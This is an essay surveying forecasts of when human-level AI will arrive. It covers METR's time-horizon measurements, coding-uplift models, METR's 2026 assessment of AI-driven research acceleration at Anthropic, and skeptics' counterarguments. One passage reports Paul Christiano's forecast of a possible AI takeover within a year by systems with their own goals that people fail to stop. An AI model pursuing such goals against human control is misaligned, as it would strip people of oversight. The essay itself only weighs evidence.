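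High estimates of the danger also don't lead researchers to agree on one policy. When AI Impacts asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster, 34% slower and 29% about the same. Portfolio also mentions another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. A person can give catastrophe a 10% chance and still worry more, day to day, about fake videos. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% thought the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals.

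Members of the public expect AI to progress more slowly than experts do, and they are more pessimistic about its effects. They predicted less progress than the experts on 71% of LEAP's forecasts. For example, they thought AI would assist with 10% of American working hours by 2030, while the experts said 18%. They learn about AI mostly by using it and from the news, which can change their views quickly. Public First polled 2,100 American adults for Politico between September 13 and 15, 2026, after several company heads had spent days warning about their own products. According to Kommersant, 63% saw a real risk that AI would destroy humanity, and 17% thought this was almost certain to happen. When asked what to do, 48% wanted to pause the development of advanced AI and 31% wanted to continue it.

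## The argument that human-level AI will arrive within a few years

Most people who expect human-level AI by about 2030 rely on some version of this argument:

1. The measured ability of AI systems has risen steadily for years.
2. The money, computing power and data behind that rise will keep growing for a few more years.
3. AI already speeds up the research that improves AI.
4. The speed-up compounds, because better AI speeds up the research further.
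5. An AI that can do AI research will soon be able to do most other cognitive work.

Steady progress and growing budgets alone would support a forecast of human-level AI, but the earlier dates of 2027 or 2028 depend on claims about AI research. Those claims are harder to check because most of the evidence is inside the companies.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure of steady progress is the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a skilled person takes. It does not measure how long the AI works, since an AI that succeeds usually finishes several times faster than the person.

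METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures a model's time horizon. METR pays professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the task's length is the geometric mean of the professionals' times on successful attempts. A model then attempts every task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the model's results, with the success rate falling from near 100% for very short tasks towards zero for very long ones. The model's 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those success rates.

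On a logarithmic time scale the curve has the formula

success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls. GPT-5, from August 2025, had an *h* of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. That doesn't mean it had an even chance on every two-hour task. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

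A model with a long 50% horizon can still be unreliable. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* inferred that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organizations in April 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 40 hours and an 80% horizon of about 6. Those two numbers give a curve with *k* at about 0.73, on which the model would reach 99% reliability only on tasks no longer than four or five minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, including very short ones. The four-to-five-minute figure is therefore an extrapolation, but it shows why an AI with a "forty-hour horizon" can't simply take over a person's working week.

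METR plots each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits an exponential. From 2019 to early 2025, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months, which means it grew about 3.3-fold a year. METR then added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. The essay *METR Time Horizons* puts the recent trend in the revised data at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months.

The latest model in METR's record as of August 2026 was Mythos Preview, which METR added in May with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The test has too few tasks of that length to distinguish between very good models. From 16 hours in April 2026, it would take seven doublings to reach 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work. AI would reach that level in mid-2028 if each doubling takes 3.6 months, or in mid-2030 if each takes seven months.

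Nobody knows whether 2,000 hours is the right target. The AI Futures Project used time horizons in its first model and now thinks that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder (AC), an AI good enough at coding that a company would rather lose its engineers than stop using AI for coding. METR's tasks are self-contained, with success criteria that a computer can check. The people who set the times are skilled, but like new hires, they lack the background that makes an experienced employee quick. METR has also found that AI does worse on messier tasks. METR's *Notes* summarize another test, in which project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code changes that passed the automatic checks.

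In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, estimates that the 50% horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks. Greenblatt had expected it to be only about four times longer. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, the estimated horizon is two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks. Ability is rising on all of these tasks, but its level depends heavily on how easily someone can check the result.

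The rise hasn't been quite steady either. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, found that progress sped up on three of four measures when companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Those models scored higher from the start and improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration.

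### Whether the inputs will keep growing

AI companies pay for larger models partly out of revenue, and Todd's figures show revenue growing faster each year. The leading companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and in early 2026 it was on course to grow eightfold. The total grew faster partly because Anthropic, which had been growing tenfold a year compared with three- or fourfold for OpenAI, came to make up more of it.

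Tenfold growth can't last long. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue that grew tenfold twice would take in $5 trillion, about Germany's yearly output. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) expect Anthropic's growth to slow soon and assume a rate of five- to sevenfold.

Some of the recent progress may also have come from a one-time shift of computing power to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success. *METR Time Horizons* credits much of the faster trend to this method. Companies initially used very little of their computing power for it. A company that uses 1% can increase that share a hundredfold without buying more chips. After that, the computing power for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the company's total, so the essay predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027.

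METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found no such slowdown. METR's staff looked for limits on algorithms, data, and the computing power for training and experiments, and found nothing significant that would stop further progress in the next twelve months. But their view of the individual limits changed several times as they learned more, and they aren't confident in it. A forecast for 2027 or 2028 needs only another year or two of growth, so this step of the argument is fairly safe for the earliest dates and gets weaker for each later year.

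### How much AI speeds up its own makers

Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. At 1x, AI makes no difference, and at 2x, an engineer does two days' work in one. Estimates range from below 1x to 12x.

METR's own experiments gave the lowest figures. Between February and June 2025, it found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower. A second experiment, which began that August with newer tools and more developers, suggested an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x, but METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) calls the new data an unreliable signal and announces a different design. As Lifland and colleagues explain, people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part, presumably because they would have had to do some tasks without it.

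Anthropic's employees report far more, with an average answer of 4x in an internal survey in April 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, users of the company's best unreleased model put their productivity at around 12 times what it would be without AI, twice what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR regards these informal polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company. METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and framing, and noted that people are bad at answering such questions accurately.

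Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used output rather than opinions to estimate how much coding agents have raised researchers' productivity. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa argues that if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, standard economic models all imply that coding agents have at least doubled what each researcher gets done. That assumption is questionable because AI tends to write more code than a problem needs, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

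An uplift of around 2x for coding therefore seems reasonable for the middle of 2026, though the evidence would also fit 1.5x or 3x.

### The uplift model

In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues turned coding uplift into a forecast. They assume that (uplift − 1), the extra speed that AI adds, doubles at a fixed rate. Subtracting 1 makes sense because an uplift of 1x means no help, and it is the help that grows. If *u* is today's uplift, *T* the doubling time and *A* the uplift at which AI counts as an Automated Coder, the time left is

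*t* = *T* × log₂((*A* − 1) / (*u* − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2x today and 20x at AC, with the extra speed (uplift minus 1) doubling every five months. The extra speed then has to grow from 1 to 19. Solving 19 = 2^(*t*/5) gives about 21 months, so AC would arrive in May 2028.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Uplift needed for AC | Months left | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
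| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 | May 2028 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | 15 | November 2027 |
| 4x | 5 months | 20x | 13 | September 2027 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | 33 | May 2029 |
| 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | 44 | Spring 2030 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 25 | September 2028 |

Raising the finish line from 20x to 32x, the median in the project's full model, delays the forecast date by less than four months. The starting point matters more, especially when it is low, because each halving of the extra speed adds one doubling time. Even so, starting from 1.04x, the bottom of METR's experimental range, gives a date in 2030. The date would be much later only if the extra speed is growing slowly or will stop growing.

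The doubling time most needs scrutiny, and it comes mainly from Anthropic's staff surveys. Average reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the extra speed above the 1x baseline grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling every two months. Mythos Preview was unusually far ahead of Anthropic's earlier trend, and correcting for this gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of respect for Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower.

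Staff probably exaggerate the extra speed, but if they always do so by the same factor, the estimated doubling time is still correct. The estimate is wrong only if the exaggeration has been growing, which could easily happen in a company where everyone is excited about the latest model. The surveys also cover a twelvefold rise in the extra speed, while the forecast depends on a further nineteenfold rise, and nobody has observed what happens to the extra speed once most of the routine coding has been automated.

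Lifland and colleagues also forecast AC in two other ways, from time horizons and from company revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. Their agreement is less reassuring because one person chose the inputs to all three. The forecasters concede that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views, and that Lifland had looked at the simple model's results before setting his own numbers.

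Their final forecasts that month differed more than the methods did. Kokotajlo's median date for AC was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Kokotajlo's 90% date was April 2030, while Lifland's was October 2070. In a simpler model that Kwa published in February 2026, with eight adjustable numbers, AI does 99% of AI research and development by about 2032.

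### What METR found at Anthropic

Between August 12 and October 29, 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen interviews, and that METR took no payment except free use of the company's models. In the assessment it published on November 5, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, and that 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate wouldn't be surprising.

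The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into a single score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that training compute didn't start growing faster over that period, so something else must explain the change.

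The 1.9 estimate is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and that the figure was 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. METR says this figure may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look steeper, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The index also favors tasks with checkable answers, and Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow. However, METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen again.

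METR guesses, without experimental evidence, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It ruled out faster growth in computing power, and its interviews and surveys were consistent with AI having doubled the pace. But it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Anthropic's staff said AI mostly assists them and rarely makes a research contribution entirely on its own, although METR saw signs that this would soon change.

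Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the public version, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that explaining the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster themselves. This is plausible, though it also serves Anthropic's interest in protecting its trade secrets.

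In August, Anthropic said in the public version of a document that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Markus Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. If anything, the public version made the speed-up sound smaller than the company's own data did, which counts against the suspicion that Anthropic was exaggerating.

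### Whether the speed-up compounds

Staff can be right that they work 12 times as fast even if their company progresses only twice as fast. Suppose that human work used to take up 60% of the time needed to turn an idea into a better model, and waiting for experiments to run on the company's computers took up the other 40%. If AI makes the people 12 times as fast, the whole process takes 0.6/12 + 0.4 = 0.45 of the old time, so it goes 2.2 times as fast. Even if the human work took no time at all, the process would go only 2.5 times as fast.

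In this example, writing code faster soon stops helping. To go further, the company would need more computing power or better experiments. If its AI chose experiments well enough to need only half as many, the waiting would fall from 0.4 to 0.2 and the overall speed-up would rise from 2.2 to 4. This is why the AI Futures Project now concentrates on research taste. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* identifies this as a weakness of the company's own models, which can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but are still much worse at choosing goals.

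Even an AI with excellent taste might not set off an intelligence explosion, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. That depends on whether AI gets better at finding improvements faster than they get harder to find. If the next doubling of AI's research ability takes twelve months and each later doubling takes 80% as long as the one before, the following two take 9.6 and 7.7 months. The total for any number of doublings never exceeds 60 months, so in principle ability grows without limit within five years, though in practice some physical limit would stop it. If each doubling instead takes 120% as long as the one before, progress gradually slows, even though AI is doing the research.

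METR's evidence favors the explosive case but doesn't establish it. METR saw no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic and concluded that the risk of still faster progress is significant. But it measured one change of pace over one year, and part of that change had causes other than AI. The argument depends on the pace continuing to rise. A second year of data in which AI's contribution grew again would be much better evidence of compounding.

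### From AI research to other work

The last step of the argument is that an AI that can do AI research would lead to one that can do nearly all cognitive work. A company with a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), an AI it would choose over the best human team, could put the equivalent of thousands of excellent researchers to work on whatever its models still did badly. If the models were poor at law, for instance, the AI researchers would work out how to train a model that was better at it.

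AI research, however, is unusually well suited to AI. Much of it is easy to check, because it consists of code that can be run and experiments that produce a number. Greenblatt's estimates suggest that easy checking can lengthen a model's horizon twentyfold. METR has found similar exponential trends outside software, but at very different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. If a model's horizon in some field is a hundred times shorter than in software, it would take between six and seven doublings to reach software's current level, or about two years at the recent pace and almost four at the older one.

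AI researchers could shorten the delay, but they would still need time to train new models and data about work that companies don't normally record. In the August forecasts, Halstead allowed for unknown delays of this kind by giving a 25% chance that the step from AC to Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) would take at least six months, however fast the research went. TED-AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The step to TED-AI has the least direct evidence of the five, since no AI has yet been able to run a research program by itself.

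### Why METR's report moved the forecasts

Lifland and colleagues published new forecasts on November 10, five days after METR's assessment. They calculated that AI was multiplying Anthropic's overall pace of progress by about 1.7. Progress had sped up by roughly 0.9 of its earlier rate, and 80% of 0.9 is 0.72, which added to the original rate of 1 gives about 1.7. Making overall progress 1.7 times as fast is a much bigger change than making people's work 1.7 times as fast. In the example with 40% waiting time, staff who worked 1.7 times as fast would make the whole process only 1.3 times as fast.

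Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, which used Kokotajlo's settings, had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November 2026. In August they had judged that events were moving more slowly than in the *AI 2027* scenario, but the AI-driven part of the acceleration was now five months ahead of it. They therefore tried several other ways of estimating the date of SAR.

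| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's record of how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in uplift per point of ECI | July or December 2027 |
| Run the AI Futures Model and keep only the runs with a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

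The straight-line result is the most informative because it still puts SAR in 2027 while assuming that progress continues at its recent pace, with no further acceleration from automation. A reader who doubts that the speed-up compounds can therefore accept the early date for SAR. Getting from SAR to TED-AI within months, however, does require research to keep accelerating.

Based on these results and other evidence, the forecasters predicted SAR during 2027 and a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028, if nobody deliberately slows development.

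There is good reason to think they moved too far. When a trusted model gives an event less than a 4% chance and an uncertain measurement then indicates that it happened, the measurement may be wrong. To raise a 4% chance to 50%, METR's findings would have to be 24 times as likely if the speed-up was real as if it wasn't. The evidence seems weaker than that, because the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and METR calls the attribution to AI a guess.

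Lifland and colleagues would presumably reply that they no longer trust the model, and they spend part of the update looking for what was wrong with it. But in that case the last row of the table deserves little weight, because it is based on only the most extreme runs of a model that had just failed. When they also required those runs to match a speed-up of 1.2x in May 2026, the date moved later. The other methods don't have this problem, though they all rely on data about one company, most of it from that company's own staff.

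### Reactions to the report

Some people close to the evidence took it very seriously. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the investigation as the work of colleagues, concluded that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy (quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious. It agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

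Paul Christiano responded with three days of talks and a long podcast interview. His forecast of a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months goes well beyond anything METR measured. A takeover would require the research to keep accelerating, the resulting systems to have goals of their own, and people to fail to stop them. Christiano calls for a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape.

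The report surprised other specialists because they had expected little speed-up. Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year. METR's own team had doubted that AI could change the overall pace much, because of diminishing returns and the dependence on computing power. Its members still disagree about how to read the evidence, though most of those who worked on the project think the pace is "about twice as fast".

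Mowshowitz thinks the early dates are possible but some forecasters have overreacted. In thezvi he puts the chance of SAR in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under", and objects to treating full superintelligence that year as the baseline rather than as one possibility. His reason is that extending an exponential turns small errors in the measured acceleration into large errors in the date. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if the companies went ahead at full speed and still had nothing close to SAR by the end of 2028.

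## The argument that it will take much longer

A person can accept everything METR measured at Anthropic and still expect human-level AI to take decades. Some skeptics think test scores are a poor guide to real work. Some think recent progress was fast because companies kept increasing computing power, which they can't keep doing. Others think today's methods lack an ability that human-level AI needs, or expect institutions to adopt AI slowly even if it becomes very good. Slow adoption would mostly delay the effects of human-level AI, but any of the other problems would delay its arrival.

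### Tests and real work

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, a November 2026 essay, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam compared benchmark-based forecasts with what AI agents do inside AI companies. OpenAI and Google had each published how often their agents succeed at tasks of different lengths assigned by their own staff. Naam used those figures to calculate the length of task that the agents complete 80% of the time, which is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The benchmark-based estimates are 41 times longer for Google, or roughly six hours, and 33 times longer for OpenAI, or roughly nine hours.

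Those six- and nine-hour figures are extrapolations. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart that Naam reproduces is about four hours, for Mythos Preview. For newer models, forecasters use a rule of thumb that the horizon doubles with every five-point increase on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). If the rule overestimates the horizon, part of the gap comes from the rule rather than from METR's tasks.

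The two sides also measure a task's length differently. METR times people doing its tasks, while OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) estimates how long a human would take and uses an AI classifier to judge whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. METR's testers are skilled but new to the project, and Naam cites an estimate that a specialist could be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates describe its own specialists, the full tenfold adjustment would shrink the gap from 33-fold to about threefold. That is close to the two- or threefold gap Greenblatt estimated for work inside AI companies.

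The size of the gap matters less than whether it is growing. At the recent pace METR measured, a doubling every 3.6 months, agents would close a threefold gap in about six months and a 33-fold gap in about 18. Naam's more serious claim is that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration*, allows a rough check. The first two rows below are OpenAI's figures for tasks that agents completed on their own. The other two come from drawing METR's curve through those figures, placing each at the middle of its range.

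| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which is somewhat slower than on METR's tasks but still very fast. The 80% horizon hardly moved. Agents became much more likely to finish a long task without becoming much more dependable on short ones. The two 80% figures are less reliable than the 50% figures because they extrapolate the curve to tasks far shorter than two hours. The last one matches Naam's 16 minutes partly by luck, because Naam raised OpenAI's success rates to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools, and the table makes no such correction.

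OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. The rise would overstate the models' improvement if researchers learned to delegate work that suits agents, and understate it if they began delegating more ambitious tasks.

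The reply to Naam is that an unreliable agent can still be very valuable if someone can easily check its work. OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. The test for an Automated Coder (AC) is a similar trade, but the company would have to be willing to give up all of its software engineers. The questions were hypothetical, and the teams include people who aren't engineers. Even so, 40% is much closer to the AC threshold than an 80% horizon of 16 minutes would suggest.

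Naam's evidence therefore counts most against forecasts that need AI to work unsupervised. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher days. But in the preceding six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. The company wants an automated researcher by March 2028, which would require its agents' reliability to improve much more than it has since March.

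### Speed bought with computing power

The speed-up in AI development could compound if AI itself is causing it, but progress that comes simply from companies spending more will slow when the spending does. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration, according to Naam, and they leave open how much of the gain came from AI.

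Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts a number on the question. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so a company whose researchers suddenly get through twice as much work has good reason to double the computing power for experiments too. Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

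If AI doubles the labor and nothing else changes, progress becomes 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as fast. If the company also doubles its research computing power, progress becomes twice as fast, and labor accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. METR credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic. Multiplying that by 55% gives about 44%, which fits Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half.

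METR is sure that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, but Tadepalli is talking about the computing power for experiments. Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA* reports that Anthropic removed METR's breakdown of progress into computing power, data and algorithms from the public version, so outsiders can't settle the matter. In Tadepalli's account, though, Anthropic bought the extra computing power because AI had made it worth buying. On that account, AI still started the acceleration, but the forecast changes because each further speed-up would require more spending on computing power.

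The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a simpler explanation in a post on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. Anthropic may just have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI did. In that case, its speed-up was a one-time change that won't cause further acceleration.

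OpenAI's recent record is a useful test because its researchers now use agents heavily. According to iXBT, agents did the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher every day in October, up from 0.5 earlier in the year. Yet OpenAI puts its own progress since August 2025 at 16.4 ECI points a year, while Epoch AI measures 14 points a year for the best models of any company since September 2024. OpenAI's rate is 17% higher, which is a small gain for so much extra work.

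The average could include a recent jump. If OpenAI kept to 14 points a year until May 2026 and sped up only then, it would have needed about 21 points a year from May to October, a pace 50% faster, to bring the average up to 16.4. Mowshowitz also argues in thezvi that the acceleration is clear only when analysts include unreleased models. But OpenAI's number comes from its own internal tracking, so the 17% average speed-up is still the best evidence that heavy use of agents doesn't automatically double a company's pace.

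Growth in Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure almost certainly has to slow before 2030. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts this spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year, and finds that it is growing fourfold annually. Three more years at that rate would bring it to about $2.6 trillion a year.

Cheaper chips and better algorithms also drive progress, however. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that US spending on AI computing grew by over 140% a year in 2024 and 2025, while AI output adjusted for quality grew by over 2,000% a year. Spending thus multiplied by about 2.4 each year and output by about 21, which means output per dollar rose nearly ninefold. If spending levelled off, these yearly gains would probably shrink, because finding better algorithms takes experiments that need computing,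 but they wouldn't stop.

If the spending argument is right, there is still a fair chance of human-level AI in the next few years, but the wait will probably be long if it hasn't arrived by about 2030.

### An ability that current methods lack

Skeptics have proposed several candidates for the missing ability. LeCun has long argued that a system trained mostly on text lacks a working model of the physical world. François Chollet, who created the ARC series of puzzle tests, emphasizes the ability to learn a new skill from a few examples. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that useful AI employees were about a decade away, partly because AI could not yet learn from experience on the job. In April 2026, The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"* reported that a growing number of researchers considered language models a dead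 end.

The crudest version of this argument, that language models can only rearrange what they have read, was refuted in 2026. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) cites OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, as a sign that an explosion in capabilities has already begun. The model could not have copied that proof, because no one had written it before.

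Learning on the job is a better candidate. Suppose a company gives the same bookkeeping work to an AI and a new employee. The AI makes four mistakes a week and doesn't improve. The employee starts with ten, and halves the number every month by remembering which clients pay late and which invoices need a second look. After two months the employee makes only two or three a week and is the better bookkeeper, although the AI would have scored higher on any test on the first day. The company can write notes for the AI, which helps with facts but much less with judgment that an experienced worker can't put into words.

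The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued for a year and a half that this kind of gap holds AI back at work, and he still thinks so. Yet in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030. The two views are consistent if automated researchers find the missing method, since an AI can lack a skill and still help to invent the training that would supply it.

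The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the gains will spread so easily. In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* (Overcoming Bias, November 2026), he observes that AI has improved fastest in mathematics and coding. Many people say this is because computers can check the answers, which gives models a clear signal to learn from. Most jobs offer no such signal. A manager, for example, may not know for years whether a decision was good.

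OpenAI's data support Hanson only in part. Between August and October its agents succeeded at an estimated 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analytical tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports. The success rate for code that serves models to users was only 25%. If easy checking were all that mattered, the order should be closer to the reverse. (A classifier may be more lenient with a status report than with code that has to run, so the comparison isn't quite fair.)

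The early forecasts would be most disrupted if AI lacked research judgment. OpenAI's researchers still think they are better than AI at choosing which ideas to test. According to iXBT, the staff who handle the later stages of training said people came up with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Some who work on the initial training had developed ideas with the coding agent Codex, and one said Codex had suggested important ones. Another researcher was not at all sure that the human advantage would last.

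So the missing-ability argument is weaker than it was a year earlier, but it still has some force. How much it changes a forecast depends on the threshold being forecast. A poor grasp of the physical world could delay high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) for many years without delaying a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) at all. An inability to learn on the job could delay both, unless someone fixes it first.

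### Slow adoption

In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity. Factory owners who first bought electric motors often put one where the steam engine had stood and changed nothing else, and they gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners had rebuilt their factories around many small motors and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow a similar path, at a pace set by people and institutions. Narayanan argued in a June 2025 debate with Kokotajlo on the Limitless Podcast that AI is powerful but controllable and will reshape society slowly.

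The American economy so far looks much as proponents of this argument would predict. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI adoption is growing rapidly but that most firms use it lightly or not at all. Its effect on productivity across the economy is small, and the recent rise in productivity growth probably has older causes.

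Even complete adoption of AI might not transform economic growth quickly. If a hospital can read every scan in a second but still has only three surgeons, patients won't get their operations much sooner. Economists call a step that holds up the rest, as surgery does here, a weak link. In Jones and Tonetti (2026), *Past Automation and Future AI*, weak links keep automation from causing a sudden explosion in growth. Moll and Imas also think AI capabilities may grow explosively without the economy doing the same. They consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline, which would still be very high for a rich country.

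Some of the other economic evidence is less convincing. Hanson notes that programmers' total pay hasn't noticeably risen, though an economist might expect it to if AI had made them much more productive. But if AI halves the price of software and customers respond by buying twice as much, total spending stays the same and programmers' total pay need not rise. Hanania says in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* that people who see AI as a normal technology prefer market indicators to insiders' opinions. One such indicator is investment in data centers, which has climbed steeply because investors expect demand to keep growing.

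People can also expect human-level AI soon but think adoption will be slow. In NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026), Clark predicted that the technology would get "really, really good" but enter the economy more slowly. Both could happen because a system could meet the definition of HLMI while most offices still worked as before.

Slow adoption could still delay the technology indirectly. AI companies need customers to help pay for computing power, and they need records of ordinary work to train models for ordinary jobs. Slow adoption would delay an intelligence explosion much less, because the explosion would take place inside the companies that adopt AI fastest. From September to October, the median OpenAI researcher's daily use of agents rose from $1,500 to $2,400 at list prices.

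### Where Erdil and Kokotajlo part

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, accepts much of this argument without dismissing the early dates. In an earlier interview, which Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* summarizes, he expected AGI in 2045 or later and found an intelligence explosion implausible. By November 2026 his median date for full automation was 2040. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) brought Erdil and Kokotajlo together and found that they agreed on more than expected. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%.

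A 20% chance within about two years is compatible with a median of 2040. The two numbers refer to different events, since full automation presumably includes physical work. Erdil's forecast also fits the spending argument, with a real chance of something dramatic soon and a long wait otherwise.

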